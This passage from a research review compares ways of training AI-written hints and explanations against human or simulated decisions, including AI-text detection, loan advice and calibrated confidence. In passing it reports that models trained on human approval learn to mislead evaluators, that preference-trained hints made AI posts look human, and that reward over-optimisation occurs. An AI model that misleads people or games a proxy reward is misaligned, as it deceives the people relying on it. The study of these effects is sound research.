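$Z_{ij}$ is 1 if person $i$ classified post $j$ correctly, $c_i$ is the person's condition, and $y_j$ is 1 for an AI post. The $\delta$ terms let a condition's effect differ between human and AI posts. The trial number $t_{ij}$ accounts for practice, which made little difference. $u_i$ and $v_j$ adjust for differences between individual people and posts. For HD-RL, the model gives log-odds of 0.693 on human posts (66.7%) and 0.438 on AI posts (60.8%). The average of the two log-odds corresponds to 63.8%, close to the unadjusted 63.7%.

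| Hints | People | Decisions | Human posts | AI posts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HD-RL | 325 | 3,779 | 66.7% | 60.8% | 63.8% |
| Simulator trained on Qwen's decisions | 350 | 3,758 | 61.9% | 48.3% | 55.2% |
| Own-accuracy reward | 326 | 3,227 | 61.1% | 48.2% | 54.7% |
| Preference reward | 97 | 1,010 | 62.9% | 44.9% | 54.0% |
| Prompting with examples | 38 | 716 | 63.3% | 42.6% | 53.1% |
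| Plain prompting | 60 | 821 | 59.9% | 42.4% | 51.2% |
| None (text only) | 81 | 1,478 | 55.0% | 45.4% | 50.2% |

HD-RL's 95% confidence interval, 62.2% to 65.3%, is well above the runner-up's, 53.5% to 56.8%. The order of the other methods is much less certain. The version trained on Qwen's decisions probably did worse because Qwen detects AI text that people miss.

Without hints, people pressed "AI-written" for 45.4% of the AI posts and 45.0% of the human ones, so they weren't telling the two apart. Hints from the untrained Qwen lowered these figures to 42.4% and 40.1%. They mainly made people less suspicious, which improved accuracy on human posts but reduced it on AI posts. With HD-RL, people pressed "AI-written" for 60.8% of the AI posts and 33.3% of the human ones. It was the only method that led people to correctly identify more than half of the AI posts, and its hints on those posts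 pointed toward an AI author much more often than the other methods' hints did.

Even so, readers with HD-RL's hints mistook a third of the human posts for AI writing, and their overall accuracy was below the 71% that the simulator had predicted. A dedicated detector is a better choice for anyone who only wants to know whether a text is AI-written. Jessica Hullman, who also co-wrote the HD-RL study, reviews audits of one detector, Pangram, in *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars*. In an audit by the research organisation Epoch AI, Pangram flagged none of 495 human passages and caught all 297 AI passages written from basic prompts, but it missed 10% of those in which the AI had imitated a particular author. AI-text detection is useful for studying explanations mainly because researchers can be sure which texts are AI-written.

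### Uneven groups

The website did not host all seven conditions at the same time, so the groups in this test were less comparable than fully randomized groups would be. For example, a link from a popular forum could have brought in unusually skilled visitors while only some conditions were running. The model's adjustment for individuals can't remove such a difference between whole groups.

People could stop whenever they liked, and those who saw no hints made 18 decisions each on average, compared with 12 for those who saw HD-RL hints and 10 for those who saw own-accuracy hints. The time it takes to read hints may explain part of this difference. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* found that persuasive explanations made people slower without making them more accurate. But reading time can't fully explain the difference, because those who saw hints from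 prompting with examples made 19 decisions each. That group had only 38 people, too few to be very confident about how well prompting can do.

The three largest groups, HD-RL, own-accuracy and the version trained on Qwen's decisions, are similar in size and in decisions per person. They may have run at the same time, which would make the comparisons among them the most reliable. It also seems unlikely that a change in visitors would produce a 9-point advantage concentrated on AI posts. The confidence intervals cover variation among readers and posts but not among training runs, and a second HD-RL run with different random choices could produce better or worse hints.

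### An accurate model with unhelpful hints

The own-accuracy policy classified 85.6% of test posts correctly, yet its readers did only 4.5 points better than people with no hints. One AI-written post shows how this can happen. It is written as if by a student who has to build a processor for a class and doesn't want anyone to do the project for them. HD-RL's hints list the sentence about not wanting this done under "carefully balanced disclaimers", a label that suggests a machine wrote it. The own-accuracy hints describe the same sentence as a way of separating cheating from seeking understanding, and they also mention "emotional vulnerability" and conversational filler. Most readers would take these as signs of a real student. The preference-trained hints even call such disclaimers "common in genuine student queries".

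Rewarding correctness had mixed results in an earlier experiment. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) is mostly about models trained on imperfect human approval, but it also describes models trained on the correct answers. On a question-answering task, these models became more accurate, but their explanations were generally unconvincing and led evaluators to choose "unsure". On a programming task, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. They were checking the program itself, so making it correct may have made it easier to judge.

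The result for hints also depends on leaving the model's verdict out of them. If readers had seen the own-accuracy model's verdicts, followed half of them and guessed on the other posts, they would have been right about 68% of the time, more than with HD-RL's hints. But readers don't reliably follow good advice. On law-school test questions used by Cohen and colleagues, people who saw only the AI's prediction agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was correct. When they also saw an explanation, their overall accuracy was 72.5%, higher than the 60% the AI reached alone. HD-RL's readers were still far less accurate than models can be on the same posts. A condition that showed the verdict would have indicated how much of that gap came from withholding it.

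### Popular hints that help less

The preference-trained policy is a closer match to HD-RL because both started from the same Qwen model and trained on the same posts with the same algorithm. Both rewards came from five small networks that took the same internal state as input and were fitted to similar amounts of human data. People preferred the preference-trained hints to the original ones in 62.2% of comparisons, but readers recognised AI posts no better with them than with no hints (44.9% and 45.4%). Readers' accuracy improved only on human posts.

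Unlike HD-RL, the preference reward never uses the correct label, so comparing the two doesn't by itself show that researchers should ask people for decisions rather than preferences. If people like hints that make an AI post look human, the policy trained on preferences learns to write them. HD-RL rewards hints only for leading readers to the right answer. The label isn't enough on its own, as the own-accuracy reward shows, or when combined with Qwen's decisions. HD-RL's advantage seems to come from having both the label and a good prediction of what people will do. Shu and colleagues did not collect preferences from people who already knew who had written each post. A reward based on such preferences would include the label too, and comparing it with HD-RL would show how much the decisions themselves add.

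Palod and colleagues' experiment helps explain why people don't always judge answers more accurately when they like the explanations. When participants found a model's reasoning helpful, they tended to believe its answer, but they weren't correspondingly more accurate. When they found it unhelpful, they trusted the answer less, which helped because most of those answers were wrong. People called the explanation that argued both for and against the answer helpful in 72.4% of responses, and accuracy in those responses was the highest of any explanation type. A preference reward could work with explanations of that kind, but researchers would have to measure people's decisions to know that they had found one.

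### Speeches in Congress

To see whether the method works on another subject, Shu and colleagues repeated it with 2,000 speeches from the US Congress, half from each party. The reader sees a speech of 50 to 250 words and decides whether the speaker is a Democrat or a Republican. The researchers used 1,200 speeches to collect 11,615 decisions from 2,413 people and fit a new simulator. They used another 500 to train the policy and the remaining 300 for a test with 480 people, who made 4,787 decisions.

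| Hints | People | Estimated accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HD-RL | 170 | 61.7% | 59.3–64.1% |
| Prompting with examples | 110 | 51.2% | 48.1–54.2% |
| None (text only) | 200 | 50.7% | 48.4–52.9% |

The replication's gain over no hints was 11 points, close to the 13.6 points in the main task, even though its simulator was fitted to about half as many decisions. The groups were also more even, and each person made about ten decisions in every condition. This makes it less likely that the main result was an accident of who visited the site when. The replication is stronger evidence against prompting because 110 people saw the prompted hints, compared with 38 in the main task.

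The speech experiment shows that HD-RL can beat prompting on a second subject, but not that human decisions were necessary there, because it did not include the own-accuracy or preference rewards or a simulator trained on a language model's decisions. Such a simulator might do better on speeches than on AI text, because the language model would not be judging whether writing came from a machine like itself.

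The reward depends on a feature of both tasks: they offer two choices, one of which is certainly right. Expected utility is then the chance of a correct decision, and its log is a natural reward. In the biopsy example, skipping the procedure has a fixed value whether or not the patient is ill, so researchers would have to decide again what to maximise. They would also need the correct label for every training case, and in some settings the decision determines whether anyone learns it. For example, a bank that refuses a loan doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid.

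## Loan decisions and a simulator refitted during training

Records of loans that a lender did make avoid this problem, because every finished loan ended in repayment or default. Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019; conference version 2021) used such records in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans* to test an early form of the idea behind HD-RL. Like Shu and colleagues seven years later, they trained advice against a model of human decisions. But their advice used pictures rather than text, and they collected new decisions from people several times during training.

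### The loop

A neural network $\phi_\theta$ turns each case $x$ into a short list of numbers $z$, and a fixed drawing program turns $z$ into a picture. A person looks at the picture, sometimes along with details of the case, and takes an action $a$. Training changes only the network's weights $\theta$, which determine the picture drawn for each case.

To improve $\theta$ by gradient descent, researchers need to know how a small change in the picture would change the decision. Recorded decisions don't directly show this. Someone who approves a loan after seeing a smiling face gives no hint of what they would have done if the smile had been slightly wider. Hilgard and colleagues therefore fitted a simulator, a small network called $\hat h_\eta$ ("h-hat"), whose response to any small change they could calculate. Training repeats four steps:

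1. Use the current $\phi_\theta$ to make pictures for a sample of cases, and show them to people.
2. Record people's decisions and fit the simulator to them: $\eta \leftarrow \arg\min_{\eta}\, \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(a, \hat h_{\eta}(z))]$.
3. Keep the simulator fixed and adjust the pictures until its predicted decisions match the correct answers as well as possible: $\theta \leftarrow \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(y, \hat h_\eta(\phi_{\theta}(x)))]$.
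4. Go back to step 1 with the new pictures.

The loss $\ell$ measures error against people's actual choices $a$ in step 2 and against the correct labels $y$ in step 3. By the chain rule, the gradient in step 3 is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat h}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat h}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}$$

The middle factor is how much the predicted decision changes when each feature of the picture changes. If these slopes are roughly right for the current pictures, a small training step improves the advice, even if the simulator is badly wrong about very different pictures. Hilgard and colleagues found that the simulator did not have to match people closely for training to raise accuracy.

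The slopes become inaccurate as the pictures change. Suppose people approve 50% of loans when they see a neutral face, 60% when they see a slight smile, and 50% again when they see a grin five times as wide, because it looks false. A simulator fitted to faces between neutral and the slight smile learns that approval rises 10 points each time the smile widens by that amount. This is correct for those faces, but it implies 100% approval for the grin. Training would keep widening the smile on good loans long after this had stopped helping, unless the simulator were refitted to new decisions on wider smiles, which can show where the effect reverses. One participant in the loan experiment complained about false smiles: "Sometimes the expressions seemed disingenuously happy, and that also threw me off."

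Hilgard and colleagues also tried to limit how outdated the simulator became between rounds. In the loan experiment, they estimated its uncertainty at regular intervals and stopped adjusting the faces if the uncertainty doubled. This cut training short only in the first round. In early rounds, they found it helpful to fit the simulator to the previous round's decisions along with the new ones. They left open how best to combine such measures.

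### Shapes hidden in point clouds

In the first experiment, each case was a cloud of 40 points in three dimensions, shown as a scatterplot. The points formed an X or an O when viewed from the right direction, but random noise hid the shape from most other directions. The network $\phi_\theta$ was just a table of six numbers that set the viewing angle.

Twelve computer science students labelled the plots as X or O in rounds of 15, and after each round the program adjusted the angle using that student's answers. The students never saw a model's prediction or found out whether they were right. Each student did up to five rounds of training, then the program reset the angle at random and the student did up to five rounds of testing. In the test phase, average accuracy rose from 68% in the first round to 91% in the fifth, and nine of the twelve students reached 100%. Practice explains little of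 the improvement, because accuracy in the first test round was only 3 percentage points higher than in the first training round.

The 91% may somewhat overstate students' accuracy, because the program ended the test as soon as a student labelled all 15 plots correctly. A student whose accuracy stays at 90% has about a two-in-three chance of doing this at least once in five rounds. At a steady 68%, the chance is under 2%, so luck can't explain most of the rise.

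The experiment also shows on a small scale why rewarding a model for its own accuracy may not help people. Even when the starting angle came from a classifier that was always right, people found the plots hard to read.

### Loan advice from a face

The second experiment used about 95,000 finished loans from the online lender Lending Club. Borrowers had repaid about half of them. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, decided whether to approve each loan. They saw the loan's main figures, such as the interest rate and the applicant's income, next to the face of an "algorithmic assistant". The faces were all variations on one actor's face, with differences in features such as happiness, trustworthiness, age and direction of gaze. Workers had to pass a quiz showing they understood that the face was not the applicant's, but nobody told them how to use it.

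At first, the faces were unrelated to the loans. The researchers collected about five decisions on each of 400 loans, fitted the simulator and adjusted the faces. They then used 200 training loans in each of the next four rounds and 200 test loans in the sixth. Every round had new workers so that people's own learning would not affect the results. The preprint reports about 6,000 decisions in total, and the later version about 5,000. The training decisions covered only 1,200 loans, but the simulator could predict responses to the faces for all 76,000 loans in the training set.

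When workers saw only the loan figures, their accuracy was 57.5%. The random faces shown in the first round lowered it, which suggests that workers were paying attention to them. After six rounds, accuracy with the faces was 69%. It was 70% when workers saw a machine's estimated probability of repayment instead of a face, and the machine's own accuracy was 73%. The workers' percentages appear to measure the accuracy of the most common answer to each loan, which is usually higher than a typical worker's accuracy, so they are not directly comparable with HD-RL's results.

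With 200 test loans, each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the faces and the printed probability did about equally well. Hilgard and colleagues wanted to know whether abstract advice could be useful while still making people think. They did not aim to beat the printed probability, because they expected crowdworkers to follow a machine's prediction more readily than professionals do. Of the workers who saw faces, 83% said they had relied on the loan data at least as much as on the advice, compared with 47% of those who saw the probability. These reports may not be reliable. Accuracy also tended to rise over the rounds among workers who said they relied mainly on the data, and one explanation the researchers consider is that the faces influenced these workers without their noticing.

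The loan simulator took only the face as input, although workers also saw the loan's figures. Once training had matched smiles to good loans, the simulator could wrongly attribute approvals based on the figures to the smile. HD-RL's simulator doesn't share this weakness because it takes the post as input as well as the hints.

### The shuffling control

Hilgard and colleagues tested whether workers were using the trained faces as more than a yes or no on each loan. They sorted the loans by whether the simulator predicted approval or refusal, then shuffled the faces at random within each group. Each loan still had a face from its own group, but usually one made for a different loan. If workers had been using only the yes or no, the shuffle would have made no difference. Accuracy fell, so they must have been using differences among faces within a group.

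These differences could still have conveyed only a single number. A faint smile for a doubtful loan and a broad one for a safe loan would convey a probability, and shuffling would scramble that too. Hilgard and colleagues argue against this reading because no single facial feature explained more than 36% of the variation in workers' average responses, while the printed probability explained 73%. But this doesn't rule it out, because workers may have responded to an overall impression that combined several features.

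The faces contained more than one number's worth of information. A simple linear model could recover 79% of the variation in interest rates and 57% of the variation in loan terms from the facial features. This information came only partly from workers' responses. The researchers also trained the faces so that another network could reconstruct the loan's details from them, to stop the faces from collapsing into two standard expressions.

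### Leaving room for what a doctor knows

In the third experiment, Hilgard and colleagues used four formulas instead of human participants to simulate doctors who use advice in different ways. They did this because crowdworkers would struggle to beat a machine's prediction even with extra information.

In this invented emergency room, a patient gets one risk point for diabetes, one for cardiovascular disease, and zero to three depending on how long the illness progressed before the patient arrived. A total above three counts as high risk. Only the doctor knows about the delay. The machine's inputs are the two conditions and two yes-or-no markers for race and income, which correlate with delay. It gives the doctor a risk score and the weights used to calculate it.

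A model trained for its own accuracy puts weight on race and income because they help predict the delay. Suppose it gives one point for each of the four features, and a patient has diabetes, both the race and income markers, and a delay worth two points. The model's score is 3, the patient's true risk. But a doctor who adds the delay gets 5 and wrongly classes the patient as high risk, because the score already accounts for it. If the model ignores race and income, its score is 1, and the doctor adds 2 to get the correct total of 3.

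| Synthetic doctor | Advice trained on the doctor's decisions | Advice trained for the model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always adds the delay | 100% | 67.4% |
| Adds it less often when race or income has more weight | 100% | 89.4% |
| Does the same, but knows the delay only roughly | 95.1% | 89.1% |
| Never adds the delay | 89.1% | 89.1% |

The machine alone was right 89.0% of the time. Training never used the delay, but the correct labels partly revealed it, since two patients with the same recorded features but different risks must have had different delays. The simulator in this experiment therefore took the label $y$ as an input, to stand in for what the doctor knew.

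The perfect scores depend on convenient assumptions. Risk was an exact sum, and the researchers gave the simulator a form that suited the formulas for the doctors. Real decision-makers often have information that the machine lacks. For example, a moderator may know a poster's history. HD-RL's simulator doesn't take the label as an input, so it could learn only how such moderators respond on average.

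### Refitting compared with freezing

Refitting does not necessarily take more decisions in total. If Shu and colleagues had split their 21,263 decisions into five rounds, each round would have had about 4,250 and taken the volunteers three to four weeks. But training would have had to wait for every round, and most of the decisions would have concerned hints from one particular run. With a frozen simulator, researchers can repeat a failed run or try a different KL penalty without asking anyone for more decisions. (The smaller total in the loan experiment doesn't show that refitting is cheaper, because a face with about ten adjustable features is far simpler than free text.)

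Refitting the simulator during training adds human decisions made with advice from the current policy. HD-RL's simulator was trained on other models' hints, so Qwen's hints were outside its training data from the start. Collecting human decisions partway through training could have shown that the simulator was overestimating readers' accuracy, and helped correct the error.

Some human judgements don't become outdated in this way. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) asked people once which of two images looked more like a third, and trained an image model on the answers together with the correct labels. To help someone classify a new image, the system shows the most similar known example from each class. With 2,000 such judgements of chest X-rays, people without medical training detected pneumonia with 79.1% accuracy,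 compared with 63.8% when the model had learned from labels alone. The examples come from a fixed collection, so training can't produce advice unlike anything people have judged, whereas training an explanation policy that writes free text can.

Gradients also can't be used directly on text as they were on faces. A face can be made 1% happier, and one calculation shows how to change all its features at once. The wording of a hint can't be changed by such small amounts, so HD-RL depends on ranking sampled hints correctly, whereas Hilgard and colleagues needed correct gradients around the current face.

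### Refitting in recent systems

Recent work on refitting has mostly used models of people's preferences or of whether they keep using a product, rather than of whether they decide correctly. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of collecting preferences, refitting a preference reward model and training a policy. A larger reward model stood in for the human judges, so they could measure true quality throughout. Policies that moved far from the starting model scored below zero on this measure after one round, but above zero at a similar distance after four. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained, meaning the proxy reward still rose without a matching rise in true quality. The best results came from fitting each reward model to the data from all rounds so far and restarting the policy from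 the original model each time. Policies that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover.

Meta has run a similar loop with real users. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained reward models on regularly updated annotator preferences and user behaviour, and compared each of the eight versions released after the public launch with its predecessor in a week-long test on users. Seven increased engagement. The exception was version 12. On user conversations, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions, yet engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues then capped this win rate at 65%. Even with regular refitting, they had to limit how far the policy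 moved in each round, as Hilgard and colleagues did with their uncertainty check.

A large enough service can do without the simulator. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares two rewards for a video recommendation system. Training on users' actual responses raised watch time by 0.610%, and training on a learned reward model raised it by 0.537%. But a model of users may stay useful across several versions of a policy. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.95 between a model's predictions of "love" reactions and the actual changes in them over ten versions of a chat model. That correlation is based on averages for whole versions, though, not differences between replies to the same message.

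Shu and colleagues already have data for a second round, because their final test recorded 3,779 decisions on HD-RL's hints. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest adding these to the original 21,263 decisions, refitting the simulator and training again from the original Qwen. The next test would need new posts, since the simulator would already have learned from decisions on the old ones.

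## Stand-ins built without human decisions

Shu and colleagues would need more months of volunteers' time to collect a second round of decisions, and many developers could not collect even a first. Several research groups have instead replaced people with an artificial reader, which may be a language model, a simple handwritten rule, or an ideal reasoner that exists only as a formula. None of these requires recorded human decisions, so their results help show what the human data in HD-RL contribute.

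### Rewarding the forecast that a paragraph supports

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, tackled the problem that language models often state wrong answers with complete confidence. They trained Llama 2, a small model even then, to write paragraphs containing phrases such as "I estimate with 75% confidence". The case $x$ is a trivia question with a known answer $y$. The policy gets a request for a paragraph on the question's topic and writes the paragraph $e$. A reader then sees the question and the paragraph and gives a probability to each possible answer. If $f(x,e)_y$ is the probability on the correct one, the reward is

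$$r(x,e,y)=\log f(x,e)_y$$

This looks like HD-RL's reward, but the probability is one reader's forecast rather than a predicted share of readers.

The logarithm is a strictly proper scoring rule. A scoring rule $R(\hat p,y)$ grades a forecast $\hat p$ once the outcome $y$ is known. It is strictly proper if forecasting the true probabilities $p$ earns a higher expected score than any other forecast:

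$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[R(p,y)]>\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[R(\hat p,y)]\quad\text{for every }\hat p\neq p$$

Suppose the model's first guess on some type of question is right 60% of the time, its second 30%, and its third 10%. The table compares four forecasts that a paragraph could lead the reader to make.

| Forecast for the three guesses | Expected log score | Expected probability on the right answer |
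|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | −0.90 | 0.46 |
| A third each | −1.10 | 0.33 |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | −1.26 | 0.56 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | −∞ | 0.60 |

The log score is highest for the forecast that matches the true rates. Scoring by plain probability would favour complete certainty, as it would with hints for posts of uncertain authorship. A trivia question has a fixed answer, and the best possible paragraph names it with certainty. But when the model can't identify the right guess, it scores best by stating how often such guesses are right.

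Forecasts of this kind help readers make decisions. Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 1, saying "I don't know" a loss of 0.3, and a right answer no loss. A reader should then answer only when more than 70% confident. If every paragraph sounds certain and 60% of them are right, the reader always answers and loses 0.4 per question on average. Suppose instead that half the paragraphs convey 90% confidence, half convey 30%, and both figures are accurate. The reader answers the first half, declines the second, and loses 0.2 on average. Band and colleagues build on a general theorem that acting on calibrated forecasts does at least as well as a range of alternative strategies. The theorem assumes that readers choose the best action given their forecasts.

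### A reader trained on Claude's forecasts

To get forecasts without asking people, Band and colleagues had Claude 2.0 read paragraphs and answer questions using only the text. Calling Claude for every paragraph during training would have been slow, so they fitted two smaller models to its forecasts, using 20,000 questions. One model lists every answer the paragraph offers, and the other gives each answer a probability. Together they form the surrogate reader, $\tilde f$, which supplied the reward during reinforcement learning on another 40,000 questions.

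Because the second model scores each answer separately, the probabilities may not add up to 100%. A paragraph that led it to give 100% to each of three answers would get the best possible log score without indicating which was right. The reward therefore includes a penalty:

$$r(x,e,y)=\log \tilde f(x,e)_y-\lambda\,\Big|\,1-\sum_{y'}\tilde f(x,e)_{y'}\Big|$$

If the probabilities sum to $Z > 1$, the excess can raise the log score by at most $\log Z$, while the penalty subtracts $\lambda(Z-1)$. Since $\log Z$ is never more than $Z-1$, any $\lambda$ above 1 makes the penalty larger than the gain. Band and colleagues used $\lambda = 5$.

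The surrogate reader gives no probability to answers missing from the paragraph, so the policy can't earn a good reward just because the reader could produce the answer without the paragraph.

Before reinforcement learning, the policy went through a training stage that needed no reader. The base model wrote eight paragraphs for each of 10,000 requests. Claude merged each set into one summary, expressing confidence in each claim according to how many of the eight paragraphs made it. Llama 2 then learned to write such summaries directly.

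The main measure of success is calibration error. Forecasts are grouped by confidence, and the error is the average gap between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers, with larger groups given more weight.

| Training | Accuracy, human readers | Calibration error, human readers | Accuracy, Claude as reader | Calibration error, Claude as reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for correct answers | 59.6% | 0.404 | 63.3% | 0.367 |
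| Summaries with stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.163 | 61.0% | 0.166 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with the surrogate reader | 60.1% | 0.116 | 64.7% | 0.108 |

The model trained for correct answers states no confidence, so readers take it to be certain and its calibration error equals its error rate. With human readers, stating confidence lowered calibration error from 0.404 to 0.163, which was most of the improvement. The surrogate reader lowered it further, to 0.116. This second drop is clear with Claude as the reader, but the 95% confidence intervals for human readers overlap slightly (0.135–0.192 before and 0.091–0.145 after).

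The human readers were also an unusually careful group. Band and colleagues tested 117 crowdworkers on one unambiguous example, gave an hour-long test to the 32 who passed, and hired the best 15. They later dropped five whose answers had stopped agreeing with Claude's. This may have removed people who had stopped paying attention, but it also made the remaining readers more like the stand-in. The instructions were to interpret the paragraphs literally and ignore background knowledge. Readers also saw the correct answer, because they had to report how much confidence the paragraph expressed in its top answer and whether that answer was right.

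Even so, their confidence ratings for the final model correlated only 0.63 with Claude's, compared with 0.89 between people in a small sample that more than one person rated. The experiment shows that a surrogate trained on a language model's forecasts can improve what careful readers take from a text. It doesn't show how people would use a stated confidence of 75% when they had their own opinion and a decision to make.

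### A language model in the volunteers' place

To test whether a language model can replace the volunteers, Shu and colleagues trained one policy against a simulator of Qwen's decisions. People reached only 55.2% accuracy with that policy's hints, compared with 63.8% with HD-RL's.

Qwen chose "AI" for 66.4% of the AI posts and 13.5% of the human posts, an average of 40%. The volunteers' average was also 40%, but they were far less accurate (51.3% against Qwen's 76.4%). A researcher who compared only how often each answer came up, and not which posts received it, would have concluded that Qwen was an excellent substitute for the volunteers.

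The simulator's log loss was 0.15 on Qwen's decisions, compared with 0.57 for the human-fitted simulator on people's. The lower figure may look like evidence of a better simulator, but log loss depends on whose decisions it measures. If $P$ is the distribution of decisions by the participants, whether people or a model, then for any post and hints

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim P}[-\log S_\phi(a\mid x,e)]=H(P)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,S_\phi)$$

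The entropy $H(P)$ measures how much the participants' answers vary, and the second term measures how far the simulator is from $P$. Qwen gives much the same answer each time, so both terms can be small. Neither term involves people, so a stand-in can be easy to predict and still be a poor guide to people's decisions. Suppose that for one post and its hints, Qwen always answers "AI" while people split evenly. A simulator that predicts "AI" with 95% probability has a log loss of 0.05 on Qwen's decisions. On people's decisions its log loss is 1.52, far worse than the 0.69 it would get by predicting 50%.

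The shortfall probably arose, as Shu and colleagues suggest, because Qwen can recognise AI text on its own, which would make the reward a weaker guide to writing hints. If Qwen recognises a post as AI-written regardless of the hints, all eight sets score about the same, and the training amplifies the small differences that remain. People can barely tell AI posts from human ones, so they depend on the hints much more. The trained hints are consistent with this explanation. GPT-5.4 classified fewer than 40% of this policy's hints for AI posts as pointing toward an AI author, compared with 81.4% of HD-RL's.

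The human-fitted simulator could have revealed the problem before anyone tested the hints. When Shu and colleagues applied it to these hints, it predicted that people would be right 55.1% of the time, the same as the unadjusted figure they observed, even though it had not been fitted to any hints from this policy.

The comparison may understate what a language model can do in this role. Although Shu and colleagues describe Qwen as acting as a human participant, the prompt only asks it whether an AI or a human wrote the text. It doesn't mention an untrained volunteer or ask what one would choose. A better prompt might help, but Lee and colleagues' results give reason to doubt it. Their simulated survey respondents were supposed to know nothing about a product and still rated it as if they did. Lowering Qwen's accuracy to 51% would not be enough either, because Qwen would also have to make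 its mistakes on the same posts and hints as people do.

### A reader with a two-question memory

A much simpler stand-in avoids the problem of too much knowledge. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) used a decision tree with at most two yes-or-no questions per decision. They wanted to predict which of a few types of explanation would work best for a task, so that only the promising ones would need testing on people. They did not use the tree to train an explanation policy.

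The explanations give each input of an AI system a weight for its influence on the output. Some follow the system's behaviour as closely as possible (faithful). Others use few non-zero weights (sparse), stay the same across similar cases (robust), or do both. A decision tree stands in for a person on three tasks: predicting the system's output, predicting how the output would change if one input changed, and detecting whether the system used a forbidden input, such as gender in a loan decision. The tree learns each task from ten examples with correct answers, so it represents someone who has worked out a reasonable strategy from little practice. It also rounds numbers to one significant figure. In a version with limited memory, it can add up the effects of only the two most heavily weighted inputs.

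When the task was to predict the system's output, faithful and sparse explanations worked equally well for the tree with full memory, but sparse ones worked best with limited memory. Researchers can change a single assumption like this in a hand-written reader and see the effect, whereas such assumptions are hard to find, let alone change, when the reader is a language model.

Nofshin and colleagues then ran matching experiments in which people diagnosed and treated imaginary aliens, so that prior knowledge would not help. They used time pressure to imitate limited memory. Of 287 recruits, 156 passed the comprehension checks, leaving about ten people for each type of explanation in each experiment. The tree had predicted 17 differences between types. Seven were statistically significant among all participants, and none was significant in the opposite direction. The other ten could be false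 predictions or real differences that the study was too small to detect.

Among the better-performing half of participants in each group, 13 of the 17 differences held up. This suggests that the tree represents people who find a good strategy, which many participants apparently didn't. But the researchers chose this half by the same scores they then compared, which narrows the spread within each group and makes differences look more certain. They had also picked many of the test questions because the tree's answers depended on the type of explanation.

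Even on the forbidden-input task, where its predictions were most accurate, the tree used a different rule from people. It learned to report a forbidden input only when the weight was above a threshold, while people tended to report any nonzero weight and were right more often. The predicted ranking still held despite this mistake. Choosing between four fixed types of explanation is much easier for a stand-in than scoring thousands of new texts, and the people at the end of the process can catch its errors.

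### A decision-maker who makes no mistakes

Another option is to assume that the reader uses information perfectly. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to pick out facts that an existing recommendation didn't reflect. In one task, a moderator judges whether a chatbot's last reply in a conversation is toxic, after seeing how one group of human annotators rated it. The model reads the conversation and lists signals, such as "promotes violence". The correct answer is the majority rating across all annotators.

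The reward imagines a decision-maker who sees the recommendation $z$ and the signals $s$, knows the exact probability $\pi(y\mid s,z)$ of each answer, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. If $\hat U(\pi,y)$ is what this action turns out to be worth when the truth is $y$, the value of the signals is

$$\hat U(\pi(\cdot\mid s,z),y)-\hat U(\pi(\cdot\mid z),y)$$

In practice, a regression on labelled cases estimates the probabilities. Training divides this difference by the gain from the best signals available for the case, and gives no reward for signals the text does not support. When no signal would help, the model earns full reward for listing none.

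Suppose the annotators rated a reply harmless, and only 20% of such replies are toxic. If utility is accuracy, the ideal decision-maker calls the reply harmless. A signal that raises the probability of toxicity to 70% reverses that decision, and is rewarded if the reply is toxic. A signal that raises it only to 45% gets no reward, because the ideal decision doesn't change. That signal might still persuade a real moderator, but real moderators' responses aren't measured in training.

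This decision-maker does not read the conversation. If it did, the signals would not help it, since Guo, Ustun and Hullman proved that an ideal reader gains nothing from an explanation computed from information it already has. The reward therefore measures how much useful information the signals carry, on the assumption that real people would miss that information without the signals.

Guo and colleagues tested this on 232 people, who each judged seven conversations under each of four conditions. Everyone saw the conversation and the annotators' rating.

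| Additional help | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Signals from ComplLLM | 60.9% | 56.7–65.1% |
| None | 49.8% | 46.0–53.9% |
| A model's verdict, toxic or not | 48.2% | 43.8–52.3% |
| Signals chosen without regard to the existing rating | 48.0% | 44.0–51.9% |

A reward built on an ideal reader therefore produced signals that helped real readers, with no human decisions about explanations in training. This is the best evidence here that human data may be unnecessary, but the comparison does not isolate the reward's effect. ComplLLM's signals came with a short excerpt and a sentence of explanation, while the rival signals were only features of the conversation. No one saw signals that the same model produced before training either, so some of the 11-point gain may come from how the information was presented.

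The ideal decision-maker also predicted people's performance poorly. Across the dataset, the annotators' rating alone was right 84.7% of the time, and combining it with ComplLLM's signals could raise this to 87.8%. People did far worse than either figure. Unless the study's conversations were unusually hard, people could have scored much higher by copying the rating in front of them. In theory, the model's verdict was the most informative help, at least as useful to an ideal reader as the signals, but people ignored or misused it and did no better with it than with no help.

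The benefit also varied widely between participants, and an ideal decision-maker has no such variation. The signals' average effect was 0.45 on the log-odds scale, with a standard deviation across people of 0.46. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one person in six gained nothing or did worse.

### Models trained to imitate people

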